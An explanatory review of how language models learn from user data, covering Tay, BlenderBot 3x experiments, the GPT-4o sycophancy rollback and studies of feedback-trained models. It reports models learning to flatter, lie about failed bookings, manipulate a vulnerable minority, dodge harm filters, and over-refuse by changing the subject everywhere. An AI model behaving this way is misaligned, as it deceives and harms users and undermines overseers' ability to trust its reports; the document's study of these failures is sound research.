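# Learning skills from user data without learning bad values

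## What a language model learns from the people who use it

A language model is a program that continues text. Chatbots and software agents that carry out tasks are built around one. Its users produce interaction data: conversations, votes on answers, corrections, work they accepted or rejected, and records of finished tasks. Developers train later versions on this data because it shows what people want and how they ask for it. The data also contains abuse, carelessness, flattery and deliberate attempts to mislead. A model trained on this contaminated data can become more skilled, meaning better at doing what people ask, while its values get worse. "Values" here means only dispositions that show in behaviour, such as honesty, refusal of harmful requests and respect for privacy, and implies no inner experience. Value degradation is a measured worsening of those dispositions after an update.

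Microsoft's chatbot Tay made the problem famous. Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016, with the persona of a young American woman, and withdrew it 16 hours later. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes the bot's website as promising that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Some users sent Tay racist and sexist phrases, and racist and sexist messages soon appeared among its more than 96,000 tweets.

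It is still unclear how the abuse in users' messages ended up in Tay's own, because Microsoft disclosed so little about how the bot learned. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) called Tay an experiment in "real-time machine learning", which would mean that the model itself was changing through the day. A Microsoft spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* blamed users who had set out to "abuse Tay's commenting skills", which sounds more like the misuse of a feature. Many of the worst tweets did come from people typing "repeat after me", though it never became public whether engineers had built that function in or Tay had picked it up. That function doesn't explain other tweets, such as Tay's answer that the Holocaust was made up when a user asked whether it had happened. That reply could have come from an update to the model, a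 store of earlier messages or text that Microsoft had collected before the launch. Tay is therefore a good example of the problem, but it doesn't establish the mechanism. Microsoft's similar Chinese bot, Xiaoice, had by then held more than 40 million conversations, apparently without a major incident, so a bot's users may matter as much as the way it learns.

### How training changes a model

The mechanism is much better understood for the models now in use. A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It uses them to compute, from a stretch of text, a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The model's error in training is called the loss. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, summed over the text. A token given a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss,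 and one given 0.01 adds 4.6.

The training program then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. It moves each weight a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss, which makes the example text a little more probable. The first and longest phase of training repeats this update, called a gradient step, over an enormous body of text. Meta reports using trillions of tokens for its own models. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a smaller dataset, starting from a model that already works.

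Training on user conversations changes the model's weights. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* explains that models do not store text like a database and cannot go back to their training data. A developer who regrets training on a batch of conversations therefore cannot simply find them in the weights and delete them. The usual remedy is to return to a checkpoint, a version of the weights saved before the update.

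Fine-tuning on example texts requires someone to supply the right answer. It is often easier to ask people which of two answers they prefer, and developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how good people would judge a response to be. A common method gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that people prefer A to B at 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If A scores one point higher than B, people have a 73 per cent chance of preferring it. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit people's actual choices.

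In reinforcement learning, the language model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and a gradient step makes the answers with above-average scores more probable and the others less probable. Because nobody has to write an example answer, the method can find good answers that no rater thought of. It can also find answers that score well for a reason the designers did not intend, which is known as reward hacking.

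### Three ways in

A model can learn from interaction data by imitation. The developer trains it to predict text from conversations, which makes it more likely to produce similar text. Developers commonly compute the loss only on the assistant's side of a conversation, so the user's words serve as context rather than as text to imitate. They may also replace a poor answer before training on it. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* describes human reviewers who judge whether responses were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful and then suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. A correction typed by a user can also serve as the better answer, though the developer has less assurance that it is correct.

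The second way a model learns from users is through reward. Users signal approval by giving a response a thumbs-up or keeping the code an assistant wrote, and training makes the approved behaviour more likely. Users can therefore teach a model behaviour that they don't show themselves. For example, people who vote for flattering answers can teach a model to flatter even if they never flatter anyone.

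The third way is memory, which doesn't change the weights. The system saves notes about a user or a task and later adds them to the prompt, where they influence the response like any other text. In the older version of Microsoft's Copilot app, a user can refuse training and leave personalisation on, so that Copilot remembers recent conversations but Microsoft does not train on them. A bad lesson in a memory is easier to find and delete than one in the weights, but it takes effect immediately, without a training run during which somebody might have caught it.

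The timing of training also matters. Most developers retrain in batches. They collect data for weeks or months, select from it, train a new version and test it before release. Meta did this with BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that it retrained on conversations with the public. Anthropic's terms reflect batch training. If users withdraw permission, their chats are left out of future training runs but stay in runs that have already started and in finished models. In online learning, the model learns while it is in use, through frequent weight updates or by writing to a memory. Makers of coding assistants have moved partway towards this by retraining a model on user behaviour every few hours.

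A shorter interval between updates lets the model adapt sooner but leaves less time to inspect the data. Each update also affects the data for the next, since people using the model in the afternoon are reacting to what it learned in the morning. Continuous data collection does not by itself amount to online learning. Meta adds data for its AI features "on a rolling, ongoing basis", but it could still train on that data in ordinary batches.

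### Which companies train on chats

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the policies of six large American developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. By late 2026 one of them, Microsoft, had partly stopped doing so. It does not train foundation models on prompts, responses or feedback from the new personal Copilot app, available since 18 August 2026.

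The others still use consumer chats on varying terms. Data sharing is on by default for ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans, but users can switch it off, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. Google trains on Gemini chats from personal accounts while a setting called Keep Activity is on, which is the default for adults, according to the anoni.net community's *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026). Meta lists people's interactions with its AI features among its training data. Anthropic uses chats and coding sessions if the user allows it, and may also use conversations that its systems flag for safety review, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*. Outside the original six, xAI (2025) may train on conversations with its chatbot Grok, but people who log in can opt out.

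These terms affect whose conversations reach the training set. Business customers are mostly absent, because OpenAI excludes them unless they opt in, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*, and xAI excludes them too. People who rate answers are probably overrepresented. OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if the user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, even if that user has opted out. Google also uses feedback from people who have turned Keep Activity off, along with their last 24 hours of chats. The training data therefore leans towards consumers who never changed a setting and people who care enough about an answer to rate it. Neither group is a random sample of users, and a rating is weak evidence that the rater was right.

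### Why one example can teach two things

OpenAI tells users that their content improves the general capabilities and safety of its models, and xAI makes nearly the same promise. User content can improve both, but improving one doesn't automatically improve the other, because of what it takes to predict a sentence.

An invented message about a used car reads, "The head gasket has gone, any fool can see that, so top up the coolant and sell it before the buyer notices." Predicting "gasket" after "head" requires some knowledge of engines, and predicting the verb that follows requires grammar. "Any fool" is probable only if the speaker is contemptuous, and "before the buyer notices" only if the speaker is dishonest. The loss is summed over all the tokens, so its gradient is the sum of their separate gradients, all acting on the same weights. A training step that makes this message more probable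 therefore moves the model towards its mechanics, its English and its attitude together.

A model trained on contemptuous messages from users might learn that a certain kind of speaker talks this way, and express contempt only in contexts that suggest such a speaker. Or the assistant's own answers might become slightly more contemptuous everywhere. Only tests on the updated model can show which happened.

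Votes raise the same difficulty more crudely. Suppose an answer opens with an undeserved compliment and then fixes the user's program. If the user presses thumbs-up, the vote applies to the whole answer, so training makes both the compliment and the fix more probable. With enough varied examples, training can separate the two, because some correct answers will contain no compliment. But if users like compliments, answers that contain them will get more thumbs-up votes.

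### A first-order account

A little calculus makes the question precise. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on example i, wᵢ the influence that the developer gives this example, and η (eta) the size of the step. One update subtracts η Σ wᵢgᵢ from the model's weights. Let M be any test score that varies smoothly with the weights, and ∇M its gradient, the direction in which M rises fastest. For a small update the change in the score is approximately

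ΔM ≈ −η Σ wᵢ⟨∇M, gᵢ⟩

where the angle brackets mean: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. If the result for an example is negative, training on that example raises M, and if it is positive, training lowers M. If it is near zero, the example leaves M where it was, however much else it changes.

Each example can affect both a model's skill score and its values score, and the question is whether the examples that change skill also change values. If they don't, the model can learn from all of them without harming its values. If the harm comes from examples that teach nothing useful, the developer can drop those examples. An example that raises skill but lowers values is harder to handle. The same formula covers reinforcement learning if wᵢ is how far an answer's reward is above the average, which makes wᵢ negative for below-average answers. It doesn't cover memory, which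 leaves the model's weights unchanged.

The formula is an approximation that holds only for small steps. A real update consists of many steps, the gradients change after each one, and the error grows roughly with the square of the distance moved. Some scores are also not smooth. A model either refuses a harmful request or complies, so the calculation needs a stand-in such as the logarithm of the probability of refusing. The values score also covers only what the developer thought to test, so an update can leave it unchanged and still make the model less honest on a subject the tests missed.

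In a hypothetical update, a model learns from 100 examples and is scored on skill and values in arbitrary units. Seventy examples are good, and each raises the skill score by 1 point and leaves the values score unchanged. The other 30 are bad, and each raises the skill score by 0.8 points but lowers the values score by 0.5.

| What the developer does | Change in skill | Change in values |
|---|---|---|
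| Uses all 100 examples equally | +94 | −15 |
| Drops the 30 bad ones | +70 | 0 |
| Gives the bad ones half weight | +82 | −7.5 |
| Separates the two lessons perfectly | +94 | 0 |

The first three rows lie on a straight line. Each point of skill gained from the bad examples lowers values by 0.625 points, and changing the weight of those examples only moves the result along the line. Dropping them gives up 24 points of skill, about a quarter of the possible gain. In practice the loss is larger, because the developer doesn't have labels showing which examples are bad. A filter that catches 24 of the 30 bad examples and wrongly discards 7 of the 70 good ones leaves +67.8 for skill and −3 for values, both worse than with a perfect filter.

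To reach the last row, the developer has to change what the model learns from a bad example, not just how much weight the example gets. In the linear account, the developer can do this by subtracting the part of the update that lies along the values gradient. If the gradients of the two scores are at right angles, values don't change and skill keeps its 94 points. But if they point partly against each other, the subtraction also removes some skill.

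A developer could also get +94 and 0 by dropping the bad examples and finding 24 more good ones. That may be the sensible choice when clean data are easy to get. Separation is worth the trouble mainly when the bad examples teach skills that the developer cannot easily get elsewhere.

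## A chatbot retrained on its public conversations

Meta measured this trade-off with its chatbot BlenderBot 3, which it opened to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022. It collected their conversations and votes, trained new versions on them, and scored those versions for both conversational quality and safety. It also released the conversations so that others could study them.

The largest version of BlenderBot 3 (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) had 175 billion weights and could search the internet and keep notes about the person it was talking to. Users could press thumbs-up or thumbs-down on any message, and a thumbs-down opened a menu of reasons such as off-topic, nonsensical or rude. A separate safety classifier and a keyword list checked each message before the user saw it. If a message looked unsafe, the bot changed the subject instead. The team cited Tay as a warning and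 wrote that nobody should deploy a retrained version before studying how the training had affected its safety.

The filters immediately let some offensive messages through. Fortune (2022) reported that the bot had repeated stereotypes about Jews, including a remark that they were "overrepresented among America's super rich". Joelle Pineau, Meta's head of fundamental AI research, responded with early figures, which Meta added to its launch post, *BlenderBot 3* (Meta AI, 2022). Users who gave feedback had flagged 0.11 per cent of 260,000 bot messages as inappropriate, or roughly 290 messages. In the same post, Meta promised that the more people talked to the model, "the better and safer it becomes over time". Meta based this promise on early experiments, most of which used paid crowdworkers rather than the public.

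### What the public left behind

A year later, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) tested that promise in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, which presented a retrained version called BlenderBot 3x. The released data cover more than 353,000 conversations, of which the experiments used the 227,637 that took place before mid-November 2022.

The researchers called a conversation adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5 per cent of its messages. By this rule, about 30 per cent of participants held adversarial or toxic conversations. That figure is uncertain because a single flagged message is enough in a conversation of fewer than 20 messages, and lowering the cut-off to 1 per cent raises the adversarial share of conversations from 26 to 47 per cent. Publicity also contributed to the abuse. A small trial before the launch, with users recruited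 through advertisements, had produced far less of it, but after the news coverage many people came to argue about politics or about Meta and its chief executive.

Crowdworkers then judged about 13,000 messages, with three people rating each one and the majority deciding. They rated 83.1 per cent of the bot's messages good, but only 66.3 per cent of the users'. In adversarial conversations the figures were 77.2 and 45.5 per cent. The crowdworkers found 10.3 per cent of users' messages inappropriate, against 1.1 per cent of the bot's. A model that imitated these users faithfully would therefore have written worse messages than the bot did, and more often inappropriate ones.

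The votes were more useful than the users' own messages, but only about 4 per cent of the bot's messages received one. Crowdworkers rated 89.7 per cent of the liked messages as good, only slightly more than the 82.5 per cent for messages without a vote. Dislikes were more informative, but the crowdworkers confirmed only about half of them. They rated as good 53.2 per cent of the messages users had marked nonsensical and 45.8 per cent of those marked inappropriate.

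Measured agreement between raters and users also depends on how ratings are counted. In an earlier, smaller sample, Shuster and colleagues treated a message as disliked if any one of three crowdworkers disliked it. Under this stricter standard, the crowdworkers agreed with 79 per cent of users' dislikes but only 70 per cent of their likes.

To label every message, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model, in this case a classifier that sorts messages into good and bad. Trained on the public's votes alone, it matched the crowdworkers' unanimous judgements 80.7 per cent of the time. Trained on crowdworker judgements alone, it reached 88.8 per cent, and about 1,900 of those judgements gave slightly better results than tens of thousands of votes. The comparison favours crowdworker judgements because other crowdworkers supplied the test answers. The final reward model was trained on both sources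 and on existing collections of safe and unsafe text.

### Training against bad replies

Ordinary fine-tuning can make good replies more probable, but it doesn't use bad ones. The researchers wanted to learn from both, so they used the Cringe loss, which *The CRINGE Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022) had introduced the year before. The name is short for "ContRastive Iterative Negative GEneration".

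The method goes through a bad reply token by token. Before a language model computes probabilities, it gives every possible next token a score. Let s⁻ be the score of the token that appears in the bad reply. The training program picks a rival at random from the other tokens the model ranks highest, favouring the more probable ones, and calls its score s⁺. The loss for this token is

log(1 + e^(s⁻ − s⁺))

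This is the preference formula used for reward models, applied to two tokens instead of two answers. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 2.13 when the bad token's score is two points higher, and 0.13 when it is two points lower. A gradient step lowers the bad token's score and raises the rival's, but the changes become small once the bad token's score is well below the rival's. Good replies keep the ordinary loss, and a constant, α, sets how much the bad replies count in the total.

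An older method, unlikelihood training, lowers the probability of the bad token without specifying a replacement. The Cringe loss specifies one, but it is only the model's own next-best prediction. If that prediction is also bad, the loss promotes another bad token.

The procedure can be repeated in rounds, with the newly trained model writing new replies to the same prompts, a classifier labelling them good or bad, and the labelled replies joining the training data for the next round. Adolphs and colleagues tried this on a chatbot with 400 million weights, using datasets that people had labelled for safety. The share of safe replies to toxic prompts rose from 59.4 per cent to 94.5 per cent after one round and 99.9 per cent after further rounds, without making ordinary conversation worse. Training with this loss can therefore make a chatbot safer when the labels mark which replies are safe.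 The experiment assumed honest labels, and Adolphs and colleagues warn that some people will deliberately give a public chatbot wrong feedback.

### Better conversation

Xu and colleagues compared ways of using the public data to improve a smaller version of BlenderBot 3, with 3 billion weights. Their main measure, the reward score, is the share of a model's replies that the reward model classed as good. The second is word overlap with replies that members of the research lab had written for the same conversations.

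| Data added to training | Reward score | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 83.3% | 16.52 |
| Public dialogue datasets | 82.9% | 16.29 |
| All users' messages | 79.0% | 15.27 |
| All bot messages | 84.2% | 16.63 |
| Bot messages with users' own votes | 85.1% | 15.22 |
| Bot messages labelled by a reward model trained on votes only | 89.5% | 16.78 |
| Only the bot messages that the full reward model labelled good | 90.3% | 16.64 |
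| Bot messages that the full reward model labelled good or bad | 90.4% | 17.48 |
| The same, after a second round | 94.5% | 17.76 |

Imitating the users lowered quality by 3.9 points from 82.9 per cent, which is the fair comparison because the imitation run also included the public dialogue datasets. Some of the fall may be unrelated to rudeness, because the test required the model to write the bot's side of a conversation, and people talking to a bot write differently from the bot. The researchers didn't report a safety score for this version, so the result is evidence of lost skill but not of worse values.

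Training the bot to imitate all of its own messages changed little, because they included both good and bad ones. The large gains came after a reward model sorted the messages. Using the public's votes directly gave 85.1 per cent and a lower word overlap, while using a reward model trained on the same kind of votes gave 89.5 per cent. The reward model could label the 96 per cent of messages that nobody had voted on, and it reduced the effect of some careless votes.

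Adding the bad replies through the Cringe loss, which trains the model against them, raised the reward score by only 0.1 points over using the good replies alone, though word overlap improved more clearly. Most of the gain in the reward score therefore came from selecting good replies.

The paper's table gives 94.5 per cent for the second round, but its text gives 90.4. The first round's figure is also 90.4, and the text describes the second round as the best result, so 94.5 is probably right and 90.4 a copying error. The discrepancy matters little because the safety experiments built on the first-round method.

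A more serious weakness is that the same reward model labelled the training data and graded the result. A model trained on those labels will tend to get high scores from that reward model, whether or not people would agree with the scores. The rise in word overlap is some independent evidence of improvement.

### No gain in safety

The researchers next tested the 3-billion-weight models on four levels of conversation, from harmless (level 0) to most adversarial (level 3). An updated safety classifier classified each new reply as safe or unsafe.

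| Training | Reward score | Safe replies, level 0 | Safe replies, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.3% | 98.2% | 64.2% |
| Good and bad labels from the reward model | 90.4% | 97.8% | 59.8% |
| + unsafe replies as bad examples | 71.3% | 98.0% | 64.8% |
| + one fixed safe reply | 39.7% | 100% | 99.4% |
| + varied safe replies | 87.7% | 100% | 99.4% |
| + varied safe replies, discouraged in harmless contexts | 90.4% | 100% | 99.6% |

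The model in the second row had become clearly better at conversation but no safer. In the most adversarial conversations, safe replies fell from 64.2 to 59.8 per cent. At the two intermediate levels, the scores barely changed.

That fall could well be due to chance. The paper doesn't state how many replies it tested, but every safety score is a multiple of 0.2, which would fit 500 replies per level. At that size, a gap of 4.4 points is only about 1.4 times its standard error. A single reply is also an unreliable sample of what a model will do. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) gives an example of a fine-tuned model that refused a harmful request on one attempt and made racist comments in answer to it on another. Xu and colleagues drew a firmer conclusion, that training which raised the reward score by seven points did not improve safety.

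This surprised the researchers, since the reward model had also learned from safety data. One of their two explanations is that "good" covers many things besides safety. The crowdworkers' ratings support this. They called 16.9 per cent of the bot's messages bad but only 1.1 per cent inappropriate, so only about one bad message in fifteen involved safety. The rest were mostly nonsensical, off-topic or inattentive, so training against bad messages mainly trained the bot to make sense.

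The second explanation is that some of the messages labelled good were unsafe. Like a thumbs-up, a "good" label on a fluent but offensive reply rewards the offensiveness as well as the fluency. Users' approval does not prevent this. In two later collections of chatbot conversations, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found slightly higher toxicity in the prompts that led to positive feedback. Neither explanation was tested directly, for instance by removing the unsafe messages from the "good" set and training again.

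### Teaching the bot when to change the subject

The researchers tried to fix this by using the updated safety classifier to find unsafe replies and the Cringe loss to make them less probable. Safety barely changed, and the reward score dropped to 71.3 per cent because the model often became incoherent. The researchers suspected that it lacked good examples for sensitive subjects. The training discouraged bad replies on those subjects, but the model's next most likely replies were a poor guide to what it should say.

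So the researchers replaced every unsafe reply with the same fixed one: "This seems to be a sensitive subject. Can we talk about something else?" The model was then trained on these replies as ordinary good examples. Safety in the hardest conversations jumped to 99.4 per cent, but the reward score fell sharply to 39.7.

The model asked to change the subject even in harmless conversations, an extreme case of over-refusal, because the same sentence making that request appeared so often in its training data. A model can lower its loss on all those examples by making the sentence more probable everywhere, without learning which conversations call for it. Judged only by the safety test, this model would have looked very successful.

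In the next version, a program extracted a noun phrase from the user's last message and put it into one of several templates, such as a remark that talking about that topic "in this context" seemed sensitive. The model therefore had to use the conversation to predict the reply. The reward score returned to 87.7 per cent and safety stayed the same, although the model still changed the subject too often.

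In the last step, the researchers put the same kind of safe reply into harmless conversations and used the Cringe loss to discourage it there. This trained the model to change the subject only when a conversation called for it. Safety reached 99.6 per cent in the hardest conversations, and the reward score returned to 90.4, its level before the repair. Word overlap fell slightly, from 17.48 to 17.18. Adding the unsafe replies as bad examples raised safety to 99.8 per cent but lowered the reward score to 88.8.

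On these measures, the repair almost perfectly separates the two lessons. It also depended on the abusive conversations, since a developer who had filtered them all out would have had no examples to show the model when to change the subject. Replacing the bot's reply while keeping the user's message as context made these conversations useful.

The 99.6 per cent figure calls for some caution because the classifier that chose the unsafe examples for training also judged the final model. On the BlenderBot data, this classifier scored 98.4 out of 100 for detecting unsafe messages, against 51.4 for the old one. But on one older set of adversarial messages written by crowdworkers, the score fell from 86.2 to 78.7. Template replies are also very easy for a classifier to recognise as safe. The test shows that the model learned to avoid offensive replies in conversations like those in its training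 data. It did not measure honesty or flattery, or whether people with serious questions on sensitive subjects received any help.

### The full-size model

The results were better for the model with 175 billion weights. The researchers ran three rounds of Cringe training and had crowdworkers judge the replies, so the scores did not come from a model that had helped train the chatbot.

| Model | Good replies | Inappropriate replies |
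|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | 85.3% | 1.3% |
| After one round | 88.7% | 1.3% |
| After two rounds | 90.9% | 0.6% |
| After three rounds (BlenderBot 3x) | 94.4% | 0.4% |

Here skill and safety improved together, so learning from a contaminated stream doesn't have to make a model's behaviour worse. In the first round, as with the smaller model, conversation improved but inappropriate replies were as common as before. They became less common in the next two rounds.

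The training had also changed, which makes the cause hard to identify. The team labelled messages with the updated safety classifier as well as the reward model, and threw out liked messages from users who had themselves written unsafe ones. In the second round, they added rules to catch repeated phrases and missing punctuation, and required the classifiers to be more than 80 per cent confident. The description of this training doesn't mention the safe template replies. Better filtering, more rounds or the larger model could each have contributed.

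The crowdworkers' test also used only harmless contexts, which had not caused the trouble in the smaller model. It covered just 213 conversations, so inappropriate rates of 1.3 and 0.4 per cent may represent only a handful of replies. The paper reports no test of the full-size model on the most adversarial level, so its results don't show whether the drop from 64.2 to 59.8 per cent would have appeared in that model too.

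Public users, like the crowdworkers, responded better to BlenderBot 3x than to the old model. Across 957 conversations, they liked 3.47 per cent of its messages, compared with 2.12 per cent of the old model's, and flagged 0.07 per cent as inappropriate, compared with 0.15 per cent. But they also marked slightly more of its messages as nonsensical and as repetitive. Both versions used the updated safety classifier, so these figures measure the whole system and are weaker evidence of the values the model had learned.

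### Older models and newer ones

Unlike current assistants, BlenderBot 3 relied mainly on an external classifier for safety, and the model itself received only a little safety training. That helps explain why more than a third of the small model's replies in the hardest conversations were unsafe before it had learned anything from the public. A model with extensive safety training has more safe behavior that retraining could erode, but that behavior may also be more persistent. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained agents first for safety and then for helpfulness. The second stage made them more helpful and somewhat less safe, but they kept most of the safety gain from the first.

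Filtering also helped a newer model. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), whose team included two of the BlenderBot researchers, trained a model with 8 billion weights on requests and complaints from a large collection of ChatGPT conversations. When a user was dissatisfied, the model rewrote its answer to address the complaint and learned to prefer the new version. This raised its score on a test of users' preferences by 2.5 points without filtering, and by 23.4 points when a reward model removed poor rewrites and prompts. The main results cover personalisation, instruction-following and reasoning, so they repeat the part of the BlenderBot experiment about skills but not the part about safety.

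## Votes, behaviour and corrections as training signals

The public's raw votes did little to improve BlenderBot. Using them to train a reward model improved the small model's conversation but did not make it safer. Developers of current assistants collect far more votes of the same kind. They can also record what people do with an answer, such as keeping or deleting a piece of code, and read what people write next. All of these signals measure a person's reaction to an answer, so training on them rewards skill along with anything else that produces a good reaction.

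### An update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear enough for OpenAI to change the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

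*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI trains its updates by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

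An invented example shows how a useful signal can have this effect. Let the total reward be (1 − w)P + wV, where P is the primary reward, V is the reward from votes and w is the weight given to votes. If a flattering opening lowers P by 0.2 points and raises V by 0.6, the total changes by −0.2 + 0.8w. Training therefore discourages flattery when w is below 0.25 and encourages it when w is higher.

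OpenAI's tests before the release generally gave good results. Users seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a poor check on a model trained on votes because it relied partly on votes itself, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on it.

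In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would count against advice that people come to regret, but not against advice that they never discover to be wrong.

How much the votes contributed to the sycophancy is uncertain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison between versions trained with and without the votes. It also found that memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

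### Users who can be misled

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a model trains on user approval alone. They simulated the users with other language models because using real people would have been costly and possibly unethical. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights that had already received safety training. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, who rated the conversations. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) then made the well-rated replies more probable and the badly rated ones less probable. KTO suits votes because it needs only a good or bad label for each reply, not a comparison between two replies.

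| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To lie about the booking or steer the user away from making one |
| Advice on a risky action | The user taking the action and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
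| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree with even the most extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, although they went against the model's safety training. The researchers found similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, which had up to 27 billion weights.

The researchers set up the simulated users to approve of harmful replies, so the experiment doesn't show how often real people would approve of them. The researchers themselves call the risky-action setting unrealistic. The booking setting needs a weaker assumption about users, because they couldn't see that the booking tool had failed, and even a sensible person would have approved of a false confirmation.

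In the therapy setting, the researchers also tried a population in which most users disliked harmful encouragement and only a minority, described in their background as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded it. When this minority made up just 2 per cent of users, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. It did so even when the background didn't call them gullible. Training favours this because the model wins approval from both groups, whereas encouraging everyone would lose the approval of the other 98 per cent. Average approval across all users would rise without revealing that the model treated the two groups differently.

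Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity also missed most of the harm. The trained models often scored about the same as the original model, and when 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the scores did not differ.

The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to mix in examples from two public safety datasets, which made up 75 per cent of the training data at the highest setting. This barely reduced harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved scores on the public tests. The model probably learned to behave well on requests like those in the safety data, which had little in common with the conversations where harmful behaviour earned approval.

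The other remedy was to have a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, filter out conversations in which the assistant's behaviour looked harmful. The researchers tried versions that used a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale, and training against the rejected replies. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about successful bookings. The model instead learned to talk people out of booking, which the filter did not catch. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

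In the therapy and political settings, the filter recognised most of the harmful replies, but the model still became harmful because it learned from borderline replies that the filter accepted. Such a filter removes the most obvious examples and leaves the ones that look acceptable. If those also earn approval, training makes them more common.

### How approval amplifies agreement

Williams and colleagues built a strong bias into their users. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when an ordinary bias in people's ratings makes a model more sycophantic. By sycophancy they mean agreeing with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) usually means training a reward model on human preferences and then training a language model to score highly on it.

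Their argument starts with a base model and a fixed reward r for each possible answer. Training tries to raise the reward without moving too far from the base model. In the ideal solution, each answer's original probability is multiplied by e^(βr), and the results are rescaled so that they add up to 1. The constant β (beta) measures how hard training pushes for reward. Let g be 1 for an answer that agrees with the false belief and 0 for an answer that corrects it. The share of agreeing answers then changes by

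Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

where Cov is the covariance over the base model's answers and Z is the average of e^(βr). The covariance is positive if agreeing answers have a higher average e^(βr) than correcting ones, and in that case training increases sycophancy.

Suppose the base model agrees with a false belief 20 per cent of the time, β is 1, and every agreeing answer earns one point more than every correcting answer. After training, the model agrees 40 per cent of the time. If it had agreed only 1 per cent of the time at first, the same training would raise that to just 2.7 per cent, so training adds little agreement when the base model rarely agrees with the false belief.

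Biologists use the same covariance to describe natural selection, in a formula called the Price equation. A trait spreads if the animals that carry it have more offspring, whether or not the trait is the reason. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the equation to track traits in language models that the reward does not target but training still selects. Flattery could spread this way if it often appeared in answers that people liked for other reasons.

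Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward to raters' preferences. When training optimises the reward only weakly, agreement grows if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Under the preference formula described earlier, this happens when the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), are positive on average over all pairs of an agreeing and a correcting answer, where p is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing one.

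The reward can favour correction even when most pairs favour agreement. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time in nine pairs and 1 per cent of the time in a tenth, the average log-odds is −0.09, so the reward favours correction. The one very clear preference outweighs the nine mild ones. Stronger training can reverse this, because it gives most weight to the highest-scoring answers, and a few of those may be agreeing ones.

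The argument assumes unlimited ratings, a reward model flexible enough to fit them, and training that reaches the ideal solution. Real training meets none of these conditions fully, so the formulas are more reliable for the direction of the change than for its size.

The researchers tested whether public reward models favoured agreement or correction on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where it had scored higher on average and less common on the rest. The same reward can therefore make a model more sycophantic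 on some questions and more truthful on others.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase in sycophancy is (1/β) log(m₁/m₀), where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) over agreeing and correcting answers. In the example above, this is exactly one point. The developer would need to know which beliefs are false and reliably detect when an answer agrees with them. A model trained against a faulty detector could learn to exploit its mistakes. The researchers did not train a model with their penalty, though they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

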